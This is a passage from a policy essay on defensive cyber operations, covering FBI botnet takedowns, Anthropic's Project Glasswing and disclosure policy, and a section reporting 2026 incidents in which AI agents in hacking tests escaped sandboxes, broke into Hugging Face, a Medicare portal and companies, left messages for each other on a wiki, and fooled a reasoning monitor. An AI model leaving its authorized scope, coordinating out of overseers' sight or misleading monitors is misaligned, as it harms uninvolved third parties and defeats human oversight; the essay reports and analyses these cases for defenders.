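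The router affidavit of December 2023 concerned the KV Botnet, a network of mostly old Cisco and NetGear routers that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon used to disguise where their attacks came from. The FBI used the botnet's own commands to find infected routers, delete the malware and block its return. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the operation reached hundreds of routers. The manufacturers no longer issued security updates for these models, and a researcher quoted in SecurityWeek's *US Gov Disrupts SOHO Router Botnet Used by Chinese APT Volt Typhoon* said the only solution was to replace them.

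A month later the FBI acted against a botnet run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Criminals had infected Ubiquiti routers whose owners had never changed the default password, and the GRU had then taken over the botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* describes more extensive changes than in the earlier cases. Agents copied and deleted stolen data and malicious files, and changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. During the operation, they also recorded where traffic was going, but not its contents, to see whether the GRU was trying to counter them. Blocking remote management would presumably also have shut out a technician who maintained a small firm's router remotely.

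In September 2024 the FBI disrupted a much larger botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices around the world. A company in Beijing controlled it, and the hackers were the same Flax Typhoon group that tried to stop the FBI by flooding it with traffic. Agents took over the company's control system and used it to send commands that disabled the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* does not make clear whether devices abroad received those commands, and it mentions notice only to American owners.

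The operation against PlugX shows how an international cleanup can keep to national limits. PlugX is malware that spreads through USB drives, and the Chinese government had paid hackers to develop one version of it. That version had a built-in command to delete itself, and French police gained access to the server that controlled it. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, for the last of nine warrants, explains that when an infected computer contacted the server, the server would request its internet address. If the computer was in the United States, the FBI and the French police would send the delete command.

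Between August 2024 and January 2025, the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over time, so these figures don't show what share of infected computers the operation missed. The command cleaned only the computer itself, so an infected USB drive might bring PlugX back.

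In April 2026 the FBI announced Operation Masquerade, again against the GRU. The GRU had broken into TP-Link routers and changed their settings for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into internet addresses. False addresses let it send selected victims to a fake email login page and steal their passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* explains that the FBI's commands collected evidence, restored the DNS settings supplied by the owner's internet provider and closed the route the GRU had used to get in. The routers were in more than 23 states. The department gave no total, but iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reported that the FBI changed thousands of routers and that over 18,000 had been hacked worldwide by December 2025.

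The FBI can sometimes stop a botnet while leaving most of the victims' devices alone. Cyclops Blink, another GRU botnet, had thousands of infected devices that received commands from a much smaller group of devices. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FBI cleaned only the smaller group, which cut the GRU off from the rest. This method isn't possible when infected devices relay commands to one another.

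### What owners learned, and what they could undo

| Case | Machines changed | Notice to owners | How an owner could undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia, 2003 | Unknown; thousands in the US Navy | None | By removing the worm by hand |
| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of servers | Email from the FBI, or through a provider; the FBI sought up to 30 days' delay | No method announced; the FBI kept a copy of each script |
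| KV Botnet, 2023–24 | Hundreds of routers | Through providers and public notices; the FBI sought up to 60 days' delay | Restarting the router, which exposes it to infection again |
| GRU router botnet, 2024 | Hundreds of routers | Through providers | Resetting the router or changing its settings on site; a reset also restores the default password |
| Flax Typhoon botnet, 2024 | Part or all of a botnet of over 200,000 devices | Through providers, for American owners | No method announced |
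| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Through providers; the last warrant application sought a delay until January 11, 2025 | No method announced |
| Masquerade, 2026 | Thousands of routers | Through providers | Resetting the router or changing its settings |

The FBI delays notice because hackers who learn of the operation might destroy evidence or change the malware before agents reach the remaining machines. This is a good reason to wait while an operation is under way. But the PlugX operation lasted more than four months, so someone whose computer the FBI cleaned in August could have heard nothing until January.

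Rule 41 requires only "reasonable efforts" to notify owners. The FBI often doesn't know who they are, so it asks internet providers to pass the message on. None of the department's announcements gives the number of owners who received it. A customer could easily mistake such a message for a scam, particularly if it says the FBI accessed their router.

Owners need the notice for practical reasons. After the FBI's operation, an Exchange server still needed its patch and might have had other malware on it. People whose passwords the GRU stole need to change them, which the FBI can't do by sending commands to a router. An owner who restarts a KV Botnet router because the internet is slow will unknowingly remove the FBI's protection.

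Reversibility is a limited safeguard because it protects only owners who notice a problem, know its cause and have the skill to fix it. The FBI acted on the Exchange servers partly because it thought some of their owners lacked that skill.

### Would the owners have agreed?

Although the FBI's legal case doesn't need the owners' consent, the moral case for acting without asking usually presumes it:

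1. The owners are victims, who never agreed to the infection and usually don't know about it.
2. The malware harms them, and helps hackers to harm others.
3. The fix removes the malware and leaves everything else as it was.
4. So they would agree if someone asked.
5. Asking them all first would take too long and might warn the hackers.

The argument that owners would agree to a fix is convincing when the fix only deletes malware. Few people want a foreign intelligence service in their router, and most Exchange owners who could remove the web shells did. The argument is less convincing when the fix changes more on the machine. The Navy wanted secure computers, but it didn't want anyone to install a patch before it had finished testing. A defender who assumed the Navy would agree because the patch was good for it would have been wrong at the time.

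Even deleting malware can conflict with what an owner wants. A company might prefer to keep it for a few days to work out what the hackers had taken. A lawyer with confidential files might want the malware gone but object to the FBI removing it. The FBI says it collected no content from the devices beyond what the warrants allowed. That answers part of the lawyer's objection, but the lawyer has to take the FBI's word for it.

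Step 5 is also weaker in some cases. In 2023 the FBI sought a warrant to disable Snake, a Russian espionage program, on just eight American computers. Forry's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* lists the city where each one was and mentions that agents had examined some infected computers with their owners' consent. Finding eight owners is feasible. Secrecy may have been a better reason for not asking them, since the Russians could have responded if word got out. Snake had also survived some owners' attempts to remove it, but owners who can't remove malware themselves can still let the FBI do it.

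Defenders could often ask for consent in advance. An internet provider could ask new customers whether the authorities may remove malware from their routers in an emergency, and record who refuses. The FBI could also ask owners afterwards whether they would have agreed, and publish the answers along with the number who reversed the changes. If 98% of a few hundred owners approved, that would be some evidence for presuming consent.

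### The risk of breaking something

While the Rule 41 amendment was still a proposal, the digital rights advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology warned in *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) that government access could further damage computers that malware had already made fragile, including some in health care and the power industry. The group wanted warrant applications to include more information.

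The FBI has responded by testing its commands first. It tried the Exchange command on one of its own servers and briefed an outside expert. For the KV Botnet, it tested its commands on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet. MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped with the tests for Masquerade. The Department of Justice reports that the router, device and PlugX operations did not affect the machines' legitimate functions.

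That is encouraging, but nearly all the evidence comes from the organisations that carried out the operations. The news reports largely repeat the department's account, and nobody independent appears to have checked a sample of the machines afterwards. If a router failed in December and its owner was notified in February, the owner might never connect the two. Laboratory tests can show that a command crashes a certain model, but not what else depends on a particular router.

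The numbers are also too small to rule out rare failures. Suppose all 4,258 PlugX removals went perfectly and the FBI would have heard about any that didn't. We could then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.07% (3 divided by 4,258). An equally reliable fix for two million routers could still break up to 1,400 of them. If we had only 500 successful repairs to go on, the same calculation would give a limit of 12,000 broken routers.

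The FBI's record may also be a poor guide to fixes made by AI. Human agents did the work and had time to prepare, and none of the official accounts describes an AI system choosing the machines or making the changes. Microsoft published its report on the Exchange attacks on March 2, 2021, and the FBI asked to begin on about April 9. If an AI system could write a fix in minutes, its operators would be under pressure to skip the weeks of testing, especially if attackers had similar systems. Welchia is the only one of these cases in which software kept finding and changing machines unsupervised. A modern system could easily avoid Welchia's flood of pings, but it would still need a way to learn what the Navy knew about its own network.

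### How far the precedent reaches

Critics of the 2016 amendment worried more about what it would lead to than about any one operation. The ABA Journal reported their objection that, in hacking cases, the amendment effectively abolishes the old requirements that a warrant specify whom or what the police will search and that it usually come from a court in the place where they will search. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the amendment changed only which court could hear an application. It said the Constitution already forbade "mass, indiscriminate rummaging through victims' computers" and that an independent court would still have to approve each operation.

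The department was right about the text of the rule, but investigators could hardly use a power that took 94 simultaneous warrants, so making it usable was a large change in practice. Since then the FBI has gone from deleting scripts in 2021 to rewriting firewall rules in 2024 and resetting DNS settings in 2026. Each change was modest and clearly connected to the malware. For the KV Botnet, the FBI stressed that it was not asking to install software on anyone's router. The FBI chose that limit itself, since the committee that drafted the amendment had expected investigators to install software remotely. The 2026 program for private companies goes further in another way, because it doesn't generally require a judge's approval for operations against foreign criminals.

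The firmest limit in Rule 41 is that someone must already have damaged the computers. Suppose an AI model finds a serious flaw in two million American routers, and hackers have so far infected 500. A judge could use the botnet provision to let the FBI into the 500, but not into the healthy ones, however likely the hackers are to reach them next. When attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, waiting for the damage will sometimes be harmful, and the FBI may well ask for a broader rule. Congress should decide whether to allow that, because the healthy routers have not been used in a crime and some of their owners will have good reasons to delay a fix, as the Navy did. Until then, protecting the other 1,999,500 routers depends on their owners and on manufacturers that can send them an update.

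## Records of AI defense offered to partners and software maintainers

A defender without a warrant can still offer help and wait for the recipient to accept or decline. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organizations use its Mythos models to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Anthropic also searched open-source software for flaws and reported them to the maintainers, many of whom had not requested the search.

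### Who got access to Mythos

When Anthropic launched the project on April 7, 2026, it made Claude Mythos Preview available to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to release the model to the public, because criminals could use it too. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

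Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join the project. Some supply power, water, health care or communications, and many maintain code that other organizations rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet its security requirements before they got the model.

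Anthropic chose the members after working for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The government may have done more than advise, since Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, written before the June expansion, cites reports that the Trump administration was fighting a plan to add 70 organizations. It also describes European allies asking why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

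Choosing members by the number of people who depend on them is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, since a fix in widely used software also protects people who have never heard of the project. But a school or small hospital with old, badly protected systems benefits little if nobody writes patches for those systems anymore. Just Security expects many such organizations to move to cloud services run by the few companies that have the best models. That would probably make them safer, but also more dependent on those companies.

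Outsiders benefited less at first because partners had asked for confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew reported that in May Anthropic began letting partners share findings with the public and with security teams at other companies. This brought the project closer to Denning and Strawser's view that defenders should warn others about threats.

Access has since widened. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches, without using the model directly. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger program, which has three levels of access and accepts applications from any security team. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, though it suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be a better home for such projects.

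### Military teams that come by invitation

The US military helps partners more directly. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has sent teams on "hunt forward" missions, in which a host government invites them to search its networks for intruders. In 2022, one team spent three months searching Lithuanian defense and foreign ministry networks. Another had gone to Ukraine in December 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion. These missions predate models like Mythos, but they are a useful comparison because the host explicitly agrees to the help.

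The host chooses which networks the team may search, and it can watch the team work or send it home. The United States also benefits, because it learns what tools hostile states are using before they appear in American networks. The host has to trust the team not to read more than it needs to, since even a friendly government might want to see an ally's diplomatic files.

A Glasswing partner runs the model on its own code and decides what to do about the results, without having to let anyone into its building. But it reaches the model through Anthropic or an American cloud company, so it needs their cooperation for every scan. Lithuania also needed American cooperation to get its team, but it knew the visit would end and could plan for that. A company that builds its daily security work around an AI model is more exposed if access ends without warning.

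### How access ended in June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, ten days after the expansion, the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a related model that Anthropic had released to the public with stronger safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

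Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards but had described it only verbally. Anthropic understood the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models could do the same and that defenders use them this way every day. If Anthropic was right about the method, the government had either mistaken an ordinary defensive request for a dangerous one or decided that the two were too similar to tell apart.

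Before the order, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For years, the department had also told companies that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

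On June 26 the department exempted some "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying it could restore the model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

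ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, did not yet have Mythos when the order came, so it lost no access. On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let the agency join Glasswing. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained that the EU first had to set up security safeguards, and that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency had no active access. The two sides then negotiated for months over what ENISA could do with the model, and the American restrictions interrupted the process. By September 10, when Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) appeared, ENISA had Mythos 5 for defensive use only, but not the newer Mythos 5.1.

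Existing partners may have lost less than headlines suggested. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which should have included the Mythos Preview that Glasswing members had been using since April. However, Defense One (2026) cited an unnamed official as saying that the National Security Agency (NSA) could no longer use Mythos to test the security of internal networks, because its authority to do so came through Glasswing.

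### How free is a partner's consent?

Nobody forced these organizations to join. Many probably felt they had little choice because they expected attackers to have similar models soon, but that pressure came from the attackers, so the organizations still consented.

It is less clear how freely a partner can keep agreeing once it depends on the model. The June order made no demands of the partners, so it did not coerce them under the tests for withdrawing access discussed earlier. But it gave them reason to take a later demand seriously. Suppose the US government told a European power company that it could keep Mythos only if it stopped buying Chinese equipment. The company would know that the government could cut off its access in an evening, and that Anthropic would have to comply even if it disagreed.

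How much losing access to an AI model matters depends on what the partner uses it for. If a hospital scans its software once and fixes what it finds, the fixes remain after the model is gone. If the hospital relies on the model to watch for intruders every night, losing it leaves an immediate gap, especially if the hospital has laid off its human night staff.

A foreign customer that switches from Anthropic to another supplier may still depend on Washington. On the day of the June exemption, according to Mayer Brown, a second AI developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Just Security suggests that allies could try to build their own frontier models, rely on both American and Chinese models, or make deals with the United States. Amodei's entente, which would offer countries the benefits of AI in return for their support, would work better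 if they could be sure of keeping those benefits.

Guaranteed notice before a model is blocked would help. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a fair and transparent process. Such a law could let existing defensive users keep a model for a few weeks while they arrange a replacement, unless the government shows that those users are a danger. The EU plans to have its own secure platform for testing advanced models ready by the end of 2026, but it will still need someone to supply the models.

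### What happens when Anthropic finds a flaw

Open-source maintainers differ from Glasswing's partners in that anyone may read their code, so Anthropic doesn't need their permission to look for flaws in it. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to get authorization before searching closed-source software. The FBI repaired routers without asking, whereas Anthropic leaves the fix to the people responsible for the software, though it sets them a deadline.

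Under the policy for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, the process works roughly as follows:

1. A Claude model searches the code and lists possible flaws.
2. A human security researcher usually confirms each flaw before Anthropic reports it. Six outside firms do much of this work.
3. Anthropic sends the maintainers a private report that identifies the flaw as found by AI, with a suggested fix if it has one. If it has many flaws to report, it first tries to agree on a manageable pace.
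4. The maintainers have 30 days to fix a flaw of critical or high severity, and 45 days for any other, before Anthropic makes it public. They can ask for another 14 days if they are making progress.
5. If they don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic tries to involve an outside coordinator, and publishes when the deadline arrives.
6. Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

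If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline falls to seven days, with a possible seven-day extension, and Anthropic doesn't have to keep to the agreed pace. Anthropic can also change any deadline when a fix is unusually difficult.

For flaws reported before 2027, the deadline is 90 days. If a patch comes sooner, Anthropic publishes about 45 days after the patch. The new policy cuts the time for fixing the most serious flaws by two-thirds, to 30 days.

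### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its open-source findings. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reproduces the figures for May 22, which can be compared with those for November 2:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087, in 680 projects |
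| Maintainers responded | 1,451 (91%) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers also responded to a smaller share of reports, as one would expect if they were falling behind.

Maintainers seem to fix the worst problems first. By May they had patched 14% of the flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical, but only about 2% of the other 1,066. A team with paid staff can move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

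The low patch rates partly reflect timing. A flaw that Anthropic reported on November 1 counts as unpatched on November 2, although the maintainers have barely had time to read the report. A fairer measure would count only flaws whose deadline has passed. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes.

False alarms probably make less difference. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. If the unchecked reports were equally reliable, about 190 would be mistaken, and leaving them out would raise the November patch rate only from 12.4% to 12.8%. But maintainers don't intend to fix some confirmed flaws, perhaps because attackers can rarely reach them.

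The count of patches can also make security look better than it is, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a flaw as patched if a fix has appeared since the report, whether or not users have installed it. According to the same page, Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals, so comparisons with May are approximate.

The 97 patches in May should be compared with the 1,596 possible flaws that Anthropic had told maintainers about. The Decoder instead compares them with all 23,019 that the model had found, which unfairly suggests that maintainers had fixed fewer than one in 200. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of these. Other people had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Until those flaws are reported, Anthropic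 knows of ways to attack software that the maintainers don't know about, and anyone who stole Anthropic's list would learn of them too.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that maintainers had patched so few flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and it offers a partial check by publishing a hash for each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't been changed. The hashes make it hard to invent a finding afterwards, but they don't show how serious the unpublished flaws are.

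### The case for slower reporting

Only Anthropic has reported that maintainers asked it to slow down, but the account is plausible. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving many worthless bug reports written by AI. Since September 11, according to TNW (2026), European rules have also required organizations that support open-source projects to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

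The average project on the dashboard has received seven or eight reports. Suppose a volunteer receives eight serious ones on the same day and fixes them one at a time. In May, Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the volunteer would need 112 days. The volunteer would patch six flaws before a 90-day deadline, but only two before a 30-day deadline. The real figures may be worse, because the two-week average leaves out flaws that hadn't been fixed yet. If Anthropic spread the reports out, the volunteer would have a better chance of meeting each deadline.

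Anthropic replies that attackers will find the same flaws. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release the models without adequate safeguards. If so, slowing the reports would give maintainers less warning without delaying attackers.

This is a strong argument for immediately reporting a serious flaw in widely used software, but a weaker one for reporting minor flaws. Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of known vulnerabilities, though that share may rise as AI makes attacks cheaper. A faster report also doesn't always produce a faster fix. If the volunteer is already working as fast as possible, a ninth report helps only if it describes something more urgent than the other eight. Otherwise it waits in the queue until the deadline, when Anthropic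 discloses the flaw publicly, including to attackers who might not have found it themselves.

Maintainers therefore have a good case for receiving reports of minor flaws more slowly, and for longer deadlines when they have many serious flaws to fix. Anthropic's policy allows for some of this, but Anthropic decides when to move a deadline. An outside coordinator could make that decision more fairly, since it would neither have found the flaw nor have to fix it.

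Anthropic could also do more of the work that its discoveries create. The $4 million it donated at the launch would come to about $790 for each flaw it had reported by November, if all of the money went toward fixing them. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits can pay for AI to write and test patches, but not for the time a maintainer must spend reading each patch before accepting it.

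### Weaknesses in cryptography that the companies kept secret

Some flaws have no maintainer who can fix them for everyone. On December 2, 2026, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, as PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries.

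The statement described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to make the move themselves, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack put any system in use at risk. The later findings affect cryptography that people rely on now, so publishing the methods would help attackers immediately, while most users would need a long time to replace that cryptography.

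That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy may not work for long. Other researchers now know from the announcement that there is something to find, and the companies point out that American labs are not the only ones looking. Meanwhile, users have to take the companies' word about how urgent the problem is. A hospital deciding whether to replace its encryption or its scanners this year would want to know how long the old encryption is likely to remain secure.

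Foreign governments have a further reason to worry, because the companies mention consulting only the US government, and the NSA spies on other countries' communications as well as protecting American ones. The agency could find a weakness very useful if those countries didn't know about it. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that US officials and the companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

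The companies could tell allied governments' security agencies which systems are affected and let independent cryptographers check their assessment of the danger. They could also publish hashes of the findings, as Anthropic does for ordinary software flaws. When the details come out, other countries could check what the companies had known by December 2026.

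## Incidents in which AI agents left their authorized systems

A company can decide to protect only its own network and those of partners who ask for help. If AI agents do the work, they also have to keep to that decision. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. Its delegated scope is the set of systems its operator has allowed it to access, and the operator can't delegate a right it doesn't have.

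In 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into systems that nobody had authorized them to enter, and none of them was doing defensive work. Most were taking tests of hacking ability with their usual safeguards turned off, and the companies did not intend them to reach real targets.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI (2026), the tests ran in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for installing software. The agents broke through that service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers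 to the exercises, and broke in to get them.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents gained administrator-level control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other services and used one to relay traffic and another to store data.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on July 19, connected it to the intrusion the next day and told Hugging Face.

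OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged the tests, but the staff on call advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken over the internal software service, shut the service down and made some fixes. It resumed testing on July 7, and the agents found another way out within days. After the breach, OpenAI disabled the test, shut down the research model, restricted the test environment's outside connections and reported the flaws to the software's maker. It also promised closer monitoring and a central process for handling incidents.

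The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7–13. The account of the earlier warnings therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

### The Australian Medicare portal

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. On June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read some of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

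OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12 but did not email Services Australia, which runs the portal, until September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the breach and its response, and promised stronger safeguards and help with Australia's cyber defenses. The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

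OpenAI has since disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company had rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. Fortune (2026) described another incident, which OpenAI had apparently not disclosed, in which its agents left messages for each other on a German wiki. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Developers have therefore probably not reported every incident.

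### Tests of Anthropic's and Meta's models

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case the task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

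Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on July 24 and sent notices to the companies on July 27. The two companies that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected the intrusions.

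Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it later concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Further checks also turned up a fourth incident, from January. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring, isolated its test environments better and set new requirements for outside testers.

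Meta's case came from the same fault at Irregular. In an August 5 statement reported by CTV News, Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 model was also doing a capture-the-flag exercise when it got onto the internet and exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular replied that the model had not escaped from a sealed environment or done anything sophisticated, and said it was writing guidance on running such tests safely. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* noted that Irregular had notified Meta and that Meta had not named the affected company. It is unclear when that company learned of the breach.

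### What the incidents can tell a defender

These cases don't show how often a defensive agent would leave its authorized systems. Most of the agents were told to attack something, whereas a defensive agent would be told to protect something and would normally run with safeguards. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. But security teams often need models with fewer restrictions, because much of their work looks like hacking.

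The Medicare case is the most relevant, because that agent crossed the boundary during ordinary research. It couldn't finish its task with the access it had, so it found a way to get more. A defensive agent assigned to stop an attack could easily end up in the same position. If the attacker keeps returning from a server elsewhere, the most direct way to finish the task is to disable that server.

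Such crossings may be rare overall but common when a model can complete its task only by going out of scope. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents. But when it recreated a test of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world because the recreated tests really were simulations.

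A defender can reduce the risk by telling the agent exactly which systems it may touch. None of Anthropic's instructions had done this, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. But instructions aren't enough, because Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its targets were real. Its explanations also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which read the model's reasoning and treated the targets as simulated. A monitor should therefore check the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

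Technical limits can also fail, as OpenAI's did, but they should be easier to set for a defensive agent than for one taking a hacking test. An agent that only disconnects machines and cancels passwords doesn't need to connect to strangers' computers, so a separate system can block those connections. Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2026) recommends isolating agents, monitoring them continuously and giving them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

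A defender that intends to stay within its authorized systems can't be sure that its agents will, and should plan for mistakes. Criminal law may not help the people affected. The law firm Sparke Helmore explains that Australian prosecutors must prove that a person intended the unauthorized access, which could be difficult if a model acted outside its limits. Given how long Australia waited to hear from OpenAI, the law should at least require operators to notify victims promptly. Because these incidents happened in tests, any oversight of a dangerous capability should cover a developer's testing as well as its products.

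### When an attack is faster than approval

Having a person approve everything an agent does would be the simplest precaution, but an attack may be over before anyone can answer. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) write that defensive systems can select a response within milliseconds. They distinguish traditional automation, which carries out preapproved actions, from agents that weigh the situation and choose among several permitted responses. In most deployments, people still constrain such agents tightly. The Cipher Brief published an argument that human approval is becoming the weak point for a specific class of decisions, because adversaries may let their machines act without it.

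The 2026 incidents provide only limited support for that argument. OpenAI's agents took just under 13 hours to get from one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control of several, which is fast but leaves time to make a phone call. Anthropic's test runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Better detection would have helped more than faster approval, because in both cases the developer's main problem was that it didn't notice the incident. When OpenAI's staff did look into an alert in June, they let the test continue.

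Other attacks are much quicker. A criminal who already has a password might copy a database in a minute or two, so someone has to decide on the response beforehand. C4ISRNET (2020) compared this to the early Cold War, when missiles cut decision time to minutes and planners turned to authorizing responses in advance. The article accepts that the comparison is limited. One important difference is that a defender can reconnect a server, but nobody can call back a nuclear missile.

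### Baldoni's proposal

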